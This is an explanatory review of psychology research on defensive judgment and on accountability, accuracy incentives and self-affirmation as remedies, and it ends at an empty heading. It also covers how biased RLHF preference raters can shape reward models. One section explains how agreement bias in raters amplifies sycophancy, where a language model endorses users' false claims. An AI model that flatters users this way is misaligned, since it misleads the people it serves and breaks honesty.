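# Accountability, Accuracy Incentives and Self-Affirmation as Ways to Reduce Defensive Judgment

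## Defensive judgment, three ways to reduce it, and how raters train AI models

Defensive judgment means rating information as weaker or less true because it threatens one's beliefs, choices or self-image. Psychologists have studied it for more than half a century and have tried three main ways to reduce it: telling people they will have to justify their judgments to someone whose views they do not know, paying them to be accurate, and having them affirm a personal value before they receive the unwelcome information. Defensive judgment now also matters to AI companies, which train their models on human judgments of which answer is better, because a rater who marks down unwelcome answers puts that bias into the training data.

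The standard case is a Stanford University study, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers chose 48 students with strong views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and one concluding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers swapped these designs between groups of students so that neither conclusion always had the better method. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well the research was done, supporters still gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The students' objections were reasonable, such as a small sample or a missing control for an important variable, but they raised them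 mostly against the study they disliked.

The pattern has also appeared in people other than 1970s undergraduates. Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and found gaps of about the same size. Their paper, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), reprints the earlier ratings in its appendix.

### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

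The most influential explanation comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which drew on several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that a person can bring to a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and this wish is called accuracy motivation. A person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. In defensive judgment, that conclusion is the person's present view, and the wish to keep it is called defence motivation.

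Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". On her account, people with a directional goal search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If the case holds together, they accept the conclusion and feel objective about it, because they do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. If they cannot build the case, they give up the conclusion.

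In the 1979 experiment, students first saw a card with only a study's result on it. After seeing the pro-deterrence result, opponents of the death penalty reported moving slightly towards it (0.4 points). They then read the details of the study's method and a list of criticisms, and reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points away from it. The criticisms gave them arguments against the study. Because the researchers supplied these objections, the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have thought of them unaided.

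Later experiments closed part of that gap. Sherman and Kunda had people read a detailed report linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Readers whose habits made the report unwelcome listed fewer strengths in its methods without any prompting, and they rated those methods as less sound. They still rated the strong parts of the method above the weak parts, so they were reading closely even as they judged the methods less favorably. In an earlier study by Kunda, women who consumed a lot of caffeine found an article on its dangers to women less convincing than women who consumed little did. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the danger as mild.

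### The same judgment from a strong prior

The comparison with men mattered to Kunda because of a rival explanation, which she conceded could account for the 1979 result. The students may not have been trying to protect anything. They may have had decent reasons for their beliefs about the death penalty, and a study that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to contain a mistake. Similarly, a physicist who reads about a perpetual motion machine can look for the error without being defensive.

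Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and that half of all studies are sound and always find the truth, while the other half are flawed and are equally likely to find deterrence or no deterrence. A sound study would find no deterrence only if the reader is wrong, which has a 10% chance, while a flawed study would find none half the time. So if a study finds no deterrence, the probability that it is sound is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If it finds deterrence, the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. A reader who is 90% sure of the opposite would get the same two figures reversed. Both readers judge equally good studies very differently without making an error of reasoning.

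In the same calculation, the contrary study lowers the reader's confidence in deterrence from 90% to 75%, even though the reader thinks the study is probably flawed. A person can therefore rate a study harshly and still honestly revise their view because of it. Guess and Coppock found something similar when they corrected what they regard as the main defect of the 1979 design, the lack of a control group. They randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

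The students reported that the mixed evidence had hardened their views. The toy example doesn't explain this, because the congenial study only brings the reader back to 90%. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even hardening is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes two Bayesians, each 96% sure of a different answer, whose views tend to move apart as they receive the same information.

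So an observer cannot tell from one harsh rating which process produced it. Watching how someone reaches a rating helps somewhat. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, do more to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result. But someone who expects an error has good reason to spend longer looking for it. The usual experiment, which gives people identical methods with either a congenial or an uncongenial result, doesn't settle the matter either. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that switching the result changes other things that affect people's reasoning along with their motivation. One of these is probably how plausible the study looks.

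Separating the two readings takes a special design. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and refugees. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above (or below) their number. The source of the message either always told the truth or always lied, and participants had to judge which. Since they thought both directions equally likely, a Bayesian would have learned nothing about the source from the message. Participants still thought that messages that favored their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. A preregistered replication a year later had the same result.

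That is good evidence that motivation distorts judgment, though the messages were unlike ordinary news. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used realistic material and tested whether the order of information affected people's views. A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whatever the order, so an order effect suggests that people are doing something other than Bayesian updating. When participants only had to evaluate a ballot proposition, it made no difference whether they learned which party backed it before or after reading the reasons. When they had to argue a side that the experimenters assigned, order mattered. Those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to support it than those arguing against if they learned their side after reading, and nearly 12% more likely if they learned it before.

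These two results conflict. Thaler's participants were also only evaluating, yet they showed the distortion. The conflict matters for AI training because people who compare AI answers are evaluating and do not usually argue a side.

### Where each method acts

What any remedy can do also depends on which reading is right. If a low rating comes from defence motivation, it should rise when the threat is removed or when being wrong has worse consequences for the rater. If it comes from a sincere belief, removing the threat does not change it, and paying for accuracy only rewards the person for the answer they were already giving.

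Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify one's judgments to others. Researchers are most interested in accountability to an audience whose views are unknown, because people who know what the audience thinks can just agree with it. Those who don't know have reason to look for flaws in their own view before a critic does, which psychologists call pre-emptive self-criticism. Accountability therefore works by making people think harder, and it has to do so while they are taking in the evidence. Kunda cites experiments by Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced bias if people heard about it before they saw the material, but had no effect if they heard about it afterwards, even though they had yet to give their judgment. Extra thought can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger found that people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to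 irrelevant details about that person.

An accuracy incentive is a payment or other reward for giving the correct answer. People lose the reward if they settle on a comfortable but wrong answer, but no particular conclusion becomes more attractive in itself. They may respond by thinking harder, which can change their judgment, or they may keep the same judgment and merely stop expressive responding, which is giving an answer one does not believe in order to show loyalty or feeling. The method requires that somebody knows the right answer and that the person answering is able to find it. Kunda lists several studies in which incentives or instructions to be accurate left a bias intact, and she attributes this to people having no better way of reasoning to switch to.

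Self-affirmation is a short exercise, usually writing about a personal value, meant to secure a person's sense of worth before a threat. It grew out of research on cognitive dissonance. In the classic experiments, people who freely agreed to argue for something they opposed then shifted their own attitudes towards what they had said. The psychologist Claude Steele interpreted this shift as a way to avoid feeling foolish, and it disappeared when people had an unrelated way to boost their self-image. Self-affirmation acts on the motive to be defensive before a person sees the evidence. Someone who already feels decent and capable loses less by admitting that an unwelcome study is sound. However, the exercise doesn't give people a reason to read more carefully.

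Kunda added a warning that applies to accountability and payment more than to self-affirmation. Most of the evidence that accuracy goals improve reasoning came from tasks where people had no stake in the conclusion. When people do have a stake, the extra effort might go into building a better case for the conclusion they want. In 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to set the goal of being accurate against the goal of reaching a preferred conclusion in a single study.

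### From a rater's choice to a flattering model

The human judgments used in AI training are mostly comparisons. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a preference rater, a person who compares AI answers, records which is better. In the simplest version, the rater records only the choice, so a vote for the more accurate answer looks the same as a vote for the more agreeable one.

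Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they match the raters' behaviour. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two.

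The last step uses the scores to shape the language model's answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A simpler alternative, best-of-N, draws several answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score.

Agreement bias, the extra credit a rater gives an answer for agreeing with a belief, apart from the answer's quality, enters at the first step. If raters give this credit often enough, the reward model will score agreement highly, and the final step will push the language model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. For example, suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores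 every endorsement above every correction. Best-of-4 will then return an endorsement 76% of the time, because it returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections.

Real reward models are less lopsided. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that, in general, sycophancy grows when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Optimization amplifies this bias but does not create it, so they trace it to the learned reward and, behind that, to the raters' preferences. If the original model almost never goes along with the false claim, optimization has almost nothing to amplify. In their computational experiments, such biases were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration.

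Sycophantic answers agree with the user's beliefs, whereas defensive judgment protects the rater's own. These beliefs are the same when raters write their own prompts or happen to share the user's view. A rater who thinks the user is wrong has no defensive reason to reward an answer that agrees with the user, and may well prefer a correction. None of the psychological experiments described above involved preference raters. Their participants were mostly students and online volunteers judging research reports, news messages and other people, so any benefit of the three methods for AI training is still an inference.

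The Bayesian objection also applies to raters. A rater who sincerely believes a false claim and a rater who cannot bear to give it up will both mark down an answer that corrects it, so the reward model receives the same data from each. Self-affirmation and payment might help with the second rater, but the first needs better information.

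## Laboratory experiments on accountability to an audience with unknown views

Much of the laboratory work on accountability comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-workers. Tetlock complained that researchers had mostly studied judgment in people who answered anonymously and never had to explain themselves, although people at work and in politics usually do. He assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to win it with as little mental effort as possible. The easiest way is to agree with the audience, which people can't do deliberately when they don't know its views.

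### Two experiments from 1983

In one of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, participants expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises a 1985 review by Tetlock, people with a liberal or conservative listener moved their stated opinions towards the listener's, and their thinking became no more complex. People with a listener whose views they didn't know kept their stated opinions, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to engage in pre-emptive self-criticism.

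In the other experiment, participants read evidence from a murder trial and judged the defendant. Readers of such evidence tend to settle on a view early and fit the later evidence to it, which gives the earliest evidence too much weight. This primacy effect disappeared among participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, and they also remembered the evidence better. Participants who learned of this requirement only after reading the evidence got no such benefit.

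A primacy effect isn't defensive judgment, though. The participants had no stake in the defendant, and accountability weakened an impression they had formed only minutes earlier. A belief about the death penalty that someone has held for twenty years may be much harder to weaken.

### Agreeing, self-criticism and self-defence

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports a larger version of the first experiment, with 325 students, and adds a condition in which people committed themselves to an opinion before writing down their thoughts. The students gave opinions on affirmative action quotas, the death penalty, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and tuition fees at the University of California. One group learned that their answers were anonymous and would go to researchers elsewhere. The others expected to defend their opinions in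 a taped conversation with another student. The experimenters told some of them that this student was consistently liberal, told others that the student was consistently conservative, and told the rest nothing about the student's views. Within each group, some students wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and others marked their opinions first.

Two coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity. The score reflects how many distinct sides of an issue a person recognises and how far the person connects them, whether or not the opinion is right. A student who called capital punishment barbaric and said nothing more got a 1. A student who thought that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person got a 3. A student who connected the two concerns, for example by supporting the penalty only when guilt was beyond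 doubt, got a 5.

The table gives the averages for the eight groups of about 40 students. Opinions run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
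| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among students who wrote their thoughts first, those who didn't know their listener's views clearly showed the most complex thinking. Their average score was still only 2.05, about the score for a paragraph that hints at another side of the issue.

Students who knew their listener's views shifted their own towards them, by about 0.7 of a point for the liberal listener and 0.4 for the conservative. This happened only among students who wrote down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic and so to occur whether or not people had time to think. These students seem to have imagined how the listener saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves.

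Expecting a listener made students' written thoughts simpler only if they had marked their opinions first. These students used the time to collect reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. Taking a position did not cause this by itself, since students who did so anonymously wrote thoughts as complex as those of anonymous students who had thought first.

These students knew about the conversation from the start, so an early warning is not enough if people record a verdict before they have thought it through. A preference rater who picks an answer and then has to explain the choice may likewise put the effort into defending it. This is an inference, because the students gave opinions on policy and did not rate anything.

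### When accountability helps

Most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) review when it does help. They argue that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know and which wants accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached a judgment than about how things turned out.

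Early warning and unknown views matter because, in the experiments above, people who already had a position defended it, and people who knew the audience's position drifted towards it. The audience's interest in accuracy matters because people prepare for the questions they expect, so employees whose manager only wants good news will rehearse good news. The audience's knowledge matters too, because people have little reason to look for a flaw that the questioner couldn't recognise.

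People resist an audience whose questions they consider illegitimate. Lerner and Tetlock warned that people who sense such an audience trying to influence their beliefs may assert their views more forcefully or stop making an effort. This makes it harder to use accountability to reduce defensive judgment, because the people most likely to find flaws in a partisan's reasoning are often opponents, and the partisan is least likely to accept their right to ask. Tetlock agreed with Beck that politicians of each party always treat the other side's scrutiny as illegitimate to some degree.

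### Answering for the method or for the result

The most disputed of these conditions is that people should answer for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) rather than for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers (2011) laid out the case for each in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, using intelligence analysts as their example.

An analyst can't control whether a war breaks out. If her superiors judge her only by results, she has a reason to match her colleagues' forecasts, since the agency can't fire everyone. If she is already on record with a bad forecast, she has a reason to insist that only the timing was wrong. People also learn to manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services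 they hadn't yet received. An analyst could do something similar by volunteering for easy questions.

Process accountability may lead people to put their effort into looking rigorous. Reviews can become rituals, and reviewers who share the analyst's outlook tend to miss the same errors. Rewarding accurate forecasts protects dissenters whose reasoning looked wrong to everyone else but who turned out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers note that organisations can combine the two approaches, as financial firms do when they pay people for profits but limit the risks they may take.

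Experimental research has mostly stressed the benefits of process accountability. A later review chapter, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describes these benefits and then discusses what that research has overlooked. When a rater chooses between two AI answers, there is often no later result to check, so the rater may be accountable only for the method.

### Grading one's own essay

In the early experiments, participants mostly answered questions about public policy or strangers. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, came closer to studying defensive judgment by having participants judge themselves. Psychology students at the University of North Carolina wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded it on qualities such as clarity, style and logic.

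Before grading their own essays, 41 of the 77 students were told that they would have to explain, justify and defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, supposedly a doctoral student who had won writing awards. The other 36 were told that their grades were anonymous. The students did not know what Becker would think of their essays. On a nine-step scale, the accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31 and the anonymous students 6.82, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

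In a second experiment, with 82 students and an eleven-step scale, the accountable students gave themselves slightly less than a B on average, and the anonymous students something between a B+ and an A−. For half the students, Becker was now a high-school senior who liked sports. The drop in grades did not differ reliably between this Becker and the award-winning one. This result doesn't fit well with the requirement that the audience be well informed, but with only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

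In the other two experiments, the researchers looked for the mechanism. In the third, with 150 students, they added a group who had to justify their grades in writing but would remain anonymous. These students gave themselves 7.94 on average, which was not reliably different from the 8.27 of students who did not have to justify their grades. Students who had to face Becker under their own names gave themselves 7.21. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that accountability lowered the grades because people could be identified. But many of the anonymous students may not have felt accountable, since 28 of 49 believed that they would have to defend their grades, compared with 40 of 45 in the named group. However, the differences in grades remained after a statistical correction for this belief.

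In the fourth experiment, with 115 students, Becker had a reputation for being either very judgmental or very relaxed. Accountable students gave themselves a grade of 6.37 when they expected the judgmental Becker and 7.78 when they expected the relaxed one. Anonymous students with a judgmental reader gave themselves 8.08. Students who expected the judgmental Becker also reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers. The researchers therefore proposed that people who expect to be evaluated think about their weaknesses and so grade themselves lower. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement* (Sedikides and Herbst, 2002) reported a further experiment that supported this mechanism.

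The original data give less support to the idea that students' grades fall because they think about their weaknesses. The judgmental Becker seems to have made the anonymous students think about their weaknesses too, yet their grades didn't fall. Sedikides and colleagues call this one mechanism among others.

It is also unclear whether the lower grades were more accurate. The researchers compared accountable students' grades with those of anonymous students, not with an independent reader's. If students overrate their essays, a lower grade will usually be closer to the truth, but a student worried about a harsh critic can grade too low. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Based on the published test statistics, the gap between accountable and anonymous students was a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the grades spread) in the first and fourth experiments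 but more than two standard deviations in the second, and the procedures were too similar to explain the difference.

### More thought and worse predictions

Extra thought did harm in an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger (1989), reported in *Accountability*. They studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken predictions that people would otherwise base on good evidence. Under Bayes' rule, such details should have no effect. If good and bad students are equally likely to be cheerful, learning that a student is cheerful does not change the odds that the student gets good grades.

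The researchers asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned irrelevant facts about him, for example that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades. Other participants also got relevant evidence, such as how interesting Robert found his courses. Before seeing any evidence, the accountable participants were told to expect an interview with the researchers about how they had formed their impressions.

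The average grade at their university was about 3.0. The table shows how far the predictions were from that average, so a larger number means a bolder prediction.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Plus evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Plus evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

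Irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme, but accountable participants' predictions moved nearly to the average, almost as close as when the evidence really was contradictory. In their written thoughts, these participants treated the details as relevant. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and a third inferred from the sports that he had plenty of energy.

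One objection is that participants reasonably assumed the researchers wouldn't have mentioned a fact unless it mattered. Tetlock and Boettger told them that the information might not be useful and that they could simply predict an average grade, but a person who expects an interview about the evidence still has some reason to use all of it.

This experiment meets Lerner and Tetlock's conditions fairly well. Participants learned early on about their audience, researchers whose views they didn't know and who had an obvious reason to ask. The conditions produced more complex thought (an average score of 2.10 against 1.50 when there were irrelevant details) but did not ensure a better answer. Whether extra thought helps depends on why people were going wrong. In cases like the murder trial, people neglect something relevant, whereas in the dilution experiment they had trouble ignoring irrelevant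 details. Tetlock and Boettger point to earlier experiments in which extra thought did help. In one, by Tetlock and Kim, accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence in the predictions was more realistic.

Defensive judgment involves both. If the students in the 1979 death penalty study had expected to answer to a critic whose views they didn't know, they would have had a reason to examine the study they liked as closely as the one they disliked. Accountability should then work mainly by lowering ratings of welcome evidence, and it might do little to raise ratings of unwelcome evidence. None of the experiments described here tested this, because none asked accountable people to rate evidence for and against a belief they already held. The dilution result also suggests a risk for AI training, because a rater who expects to justify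 a choice may find meaning in the many incidental details of a long answer.

All of these findings call for caution because the groups were small. The dilution experiment began with 10 students in each condition, and each figure in the table averages 20 students. With two groups of 20, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The key result, that accountability worsened dilution, narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. It appeared again when participants estimated the chance that a psychotherapy patient had abused a child, but the published statistics imply that the same 160 students made both predictions, so this was not an independent replication.

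Researchers repeated some of the other findings, but in each case the team was repeating its own result with its own materials. Tetlock's group found the effect on complexity of a listener whose views were unknown in 1983 and again in 1989, and Sedikides and colleagues found lower self-grades in all four of their experiments. This is weaker support than a preregistered replication by outsiders, who would publish their plan before collecting the data.

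### Answering to one's own colleagues

The students in these experiments expected to talk to a stranger, whereas professionals usually answer to people whose preferences they know well. Brown's 1999 experiment, *Do the Right Thing*, tested staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. They judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data on them and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to be accountable for their predictions. The research was a good guide for some participants and a poor one for others.

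Research and account staff, whose supervisors tended to like quantitative analysis, gave the research more weight when they were accountable. Creative staff gave it less, and their supervisors tended to favour empathy and personal judgment. Each group leaned towards the way of deciding that the people it answered to would accept. This could make it harder for a group drawn from different departments to agree.

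Accountable staff also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students had become less confident, possibly because they did not know their audience's views. One encouraging result of the advertising study was that accountable participants relied more on their own judgment when the research was poor, so they were paying attention to its quality. Brown's results are a warning for anyone who wants to apply the method in a workplace, because employees can often guess what their audience wants without being told.

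Accountability can also make people hold on to their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to keep putting resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Hall's (2015) review of later research lists age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations among the other harms linked to accountability.

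### What people think and what they say

Lerner and Tetlock asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. The murder trial experiment suggests that it changes how they think. If accountability had only made people more careful in stating a verdict, warning them after they had read the evidence should have worked too. The improvement in memory also suggests that people read the evidence differently.

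The dilution experiment directly tested whether accountable people choose moderate answers only to avoid embarrassment. Someone with only that motive would stay near the middle of the scale whatever the evidence, but accountable students did not. When they knew only how much Robert studied, their predictions were as extreme as other students', and when further evidence pointed the same way, theirs were more extreme. Irrelevant details pulled their predictions toward the middle, and their written thoughts show that they had taken those details seriously. The complexity of those thoughts statistically accounted for part of the effect of accountability.

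The 1989 experiment with 325 students suggests that accountability affected both how students thought and what they were willing to say. Accountable and anonymous students received the same promise that their private thoughts would stay confidential, and those accountable to a listener whose views they did not know still wrote more complex thoughts. But when the researchers adjusted for what the students had written privately, the shift towards a known liberal or conservative listener shrank but did not disappear. So some students probably expressed more agreement with the listener than they felt. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own once the audience has gone.

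The self-grading experiments give the weakest evidence on whether accountability changes people's private views or only how they present themselves. Students who had to justify their grades anonymously graded themselves much like students who had nothing to justify, as one would expect if identifiable students lowered their grades to avoid seeming conceited. Sedikides and colleagues say their measure can't separate the two kinds of change, and they suggest asking people again a week or a month later.

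For AI training, the distinction matters less than for psychology, because a reward model learns only from the choice a rater records. A rater who privately dislikes a correction but marks it as the better answer still provides good data. Careful thought doesn't improve the data if the rater then records whatever the company seems to want.

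## Laboratory experiments on self-affirmation

Accountability gives people a reason to look for flaws in their own views, while self-affirmation is supposed to make finding them less painful. Claude Steele set out the theory of self-affirmation in *The Psychology of Self-Affirmation* (1988). He assumed that people need to see themselves as "adaptively and morally adequate", or roughly as capable and good. This overall sense of worth, which he called self-integrity, doesn't depend on any single ability or belief. According to Sherman and Hartson's *Reconciling Self-Protection with Self-Improvement* (2011), it can rest on a person's roles, values, group identities, beliefs, goals and relationships.

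A smoker who reads that smoking causes cancer has reason to think she has been foolish. She could quit, or she could tell herself that one cigarette a day hardly counts. According to Steele's theory, she could also think about something else she values in herself, such as being a good friend. Because she is protecting an overall sense of worth, security in one part of her life can make up for a threat in another, and she has less need to find fault with the evidence. In a 2006 review, Sherman and Cohen described defensive responses as normal and useful for protecting self-integrity, but harmful when they stop people from learning something important.

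Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, designed their experiments partly to test Steele's theory against older ones that did not make the same prediction. Earlier research had found that people with high self-esteem were harder to persuade, presumably because they trusted their own beliefs more, which suggested that a boost to self-worth might make people more stubborn. Cognitive dissonance theory, in its simplest form, gives no reason to expect any effect, because thinking about one's sense of humour does not resolve a conflict between a belief and a piece of evidence.

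### How to run the exercise

Most experiments use a version of the same writing task. The steps below follow the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues and a later one in *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2009).

1. Tell participants that the session contains two unrelated studies, one about personal values and one about the material they will judge.
2. Give them a list of ten or eleven qualities and values to rank by personal importance. The 2000 list had artistic skills, sense of humour, relations with friends and family, spontaneity, social skills, athletics, musical ability, physical attractiveness, creativity, business skills and romantic values. Leave out anything connected with the topic they will judge.
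3. Assign each person at random to the affirmation group or the control group.
4. Ask people in the affirmation group to write about why their top-ranked value matters to them, and to describe a time when it did.
5. Ask people in the control group to write about why their ninth-ranked value might matter to somebody else.
6. Give everyone the unwelcome information and then collect their ratings.
7. Ask what they thought the study was about, and then explain its real purpose.

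The writing is short enough that, in a study Sherman and colleagues ran on a commuter train, the ranking, the essay, an article and all the ratings took about 15 minutes in total. They also checked whether the exercise had worked as intended, using eight statements such as "I feel that I'm basically a moral person". On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had written about their top value averaged 6.17, and the control group averaged 5.69.

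Cohen and colleagues had control participants in their first experiment list everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours, because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into self-affirmation. But a food list differs from the affirmation group's essay about a proud moment in several ways, so a difference between the groups could come from something other than self-worth. Writing about a low-ranked value is a closer match to the affirmation essay.

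### Evidence on the death penalty and a debate on abortion

For that first experiment, the researchers recruited 72 students who were strongly for or against the death penalty and told them that the study was about memory. After writing either the essay or the food list, the students read a four-page report, supposedly by two Yale researchers, that attacked their own position. Supporters read that murder rates had gone up in 12 of 14 states after the death penalty was introduced, while opponents read that the rates had gone down. Both versions described the same methods. To make the topic seem incidental, the experimenter offered a choice between this report and a dry article on linguistics, and when two students picked linguistics, he pretended that an assistant had lost it.

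The second experiment used the same reports with 80 Stanford students but replaced the essay with praise. Everyone took a test of "social perceptiveness". The experimenter told the affirmed students they had scored in the top 5% and told the others they would get their results later.

In the third experiment, 64 Stanford students with strong views on abortion read a debate between a pro-choice and a pro-life student. They then wrote about the value they had ranked either first or ninth, and rated both debaters on qualities such as how reasonable, informed and biased they were.

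The last column of the table gives approximate effect sizes in standard deviations, worked out from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Measure | Affirmed | Not affirmed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty, essay | Favourable response to the report (standardised) | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Death penalty, essay | Attitude change towards the report (13-point scale) | 1.74 | 1.56 | under 0.25 |
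| Death penalty, praise | Attitude change towards the report (7-point scale) | 1.93 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Death penalty, praise | How convincing the report was (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 4.13 | 0.46 |
| Abortion, essay | Extra credit for own side's debater | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.59 |
| Abortion, essay | Confidence in own view after the debate (1 to 9) | 5.53 | 6.35 | 0.66 |

These moderate effects bear on the Bayesian objection to the 1979 death penalty study. Writing an essay about one's sense of humour shouldn't change a sincere belief, so some of the harshness was probably defensive.

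In the essay experiment, affirmed students thought better of the report and its authors, but their attitudes toward the death penalty changed no more than other students' did. Cohen and colleagues then switched to what they considered a stronger affirmation and asked almost only about attitudes. This time, 61.9% of affirmed students shifted by at least two points, against 39.5% of the others. The evidence that affirmation changes attitudes therefore comes from flattery about a test score, not from the usual exercise.

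In the abortion experiment, the researchers expected affirmed students to rate the opposing debater more favorably than other students did. Instead, the reliable difference was that affirmed students rated their own side's debater lower, at 5.76 compared with 6.17. They also rated the opponent higher, at 4.76 compared with 4.43, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The two shifts are nearly the same size (0.41 and 0.33), so these results don't justify concluding that affirmation affects ratings of only one side. Most of the change came from pro-choice students, who rated their own debater 2.35 points above the opponent without the exercise and 1.03 points above with it. (The article prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its overall averages.) Among pro-life students, the gap was 1.13 without the exercise and 0.97 with it.

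### Coffee drinkers and a warning about caffeine

*How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) added a measure that is harder to control than the written opinions in these studies. The 84 participants were coffee drinkers, for whom a warning about caffeine is a threat, and people who don't drink coffee. Some people in each group did a self-affirmation before reading information that linked caffeine to health problems. They then did a lexical decision task, in which people decide as fast as they can whether each string of letters is a word. People recognise a word faster if related ideas are already on their minds, so quick responses to threat-related words suggest that the reader has taken in the warning.

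Among coffee drinkers, self-affirmation made thoughts related to the threat more accessible. Those who were affirmed also rated the message as better and were more inclined to take precautions. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 21 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The observed effects were therefore probably at least that large, but the experiment was too small to estimate them precisely.

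The result on the word task makes it less likely that affirmed people merely become more polite about unwelcome messages. They seem to have taken in the threat, which fits with two experiments on other health risks that Sherman and Hartson describe. Affirmed smokers rated graphic pictures for cigarette packets as more threatening and more relevant to themselves than other smokers did. In a study of words linking alcohol to breast cancer, moderately heavy drinkers' attention shifted towards the words if they had done the exercise and away from them if they hadn't.

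### Why it might work

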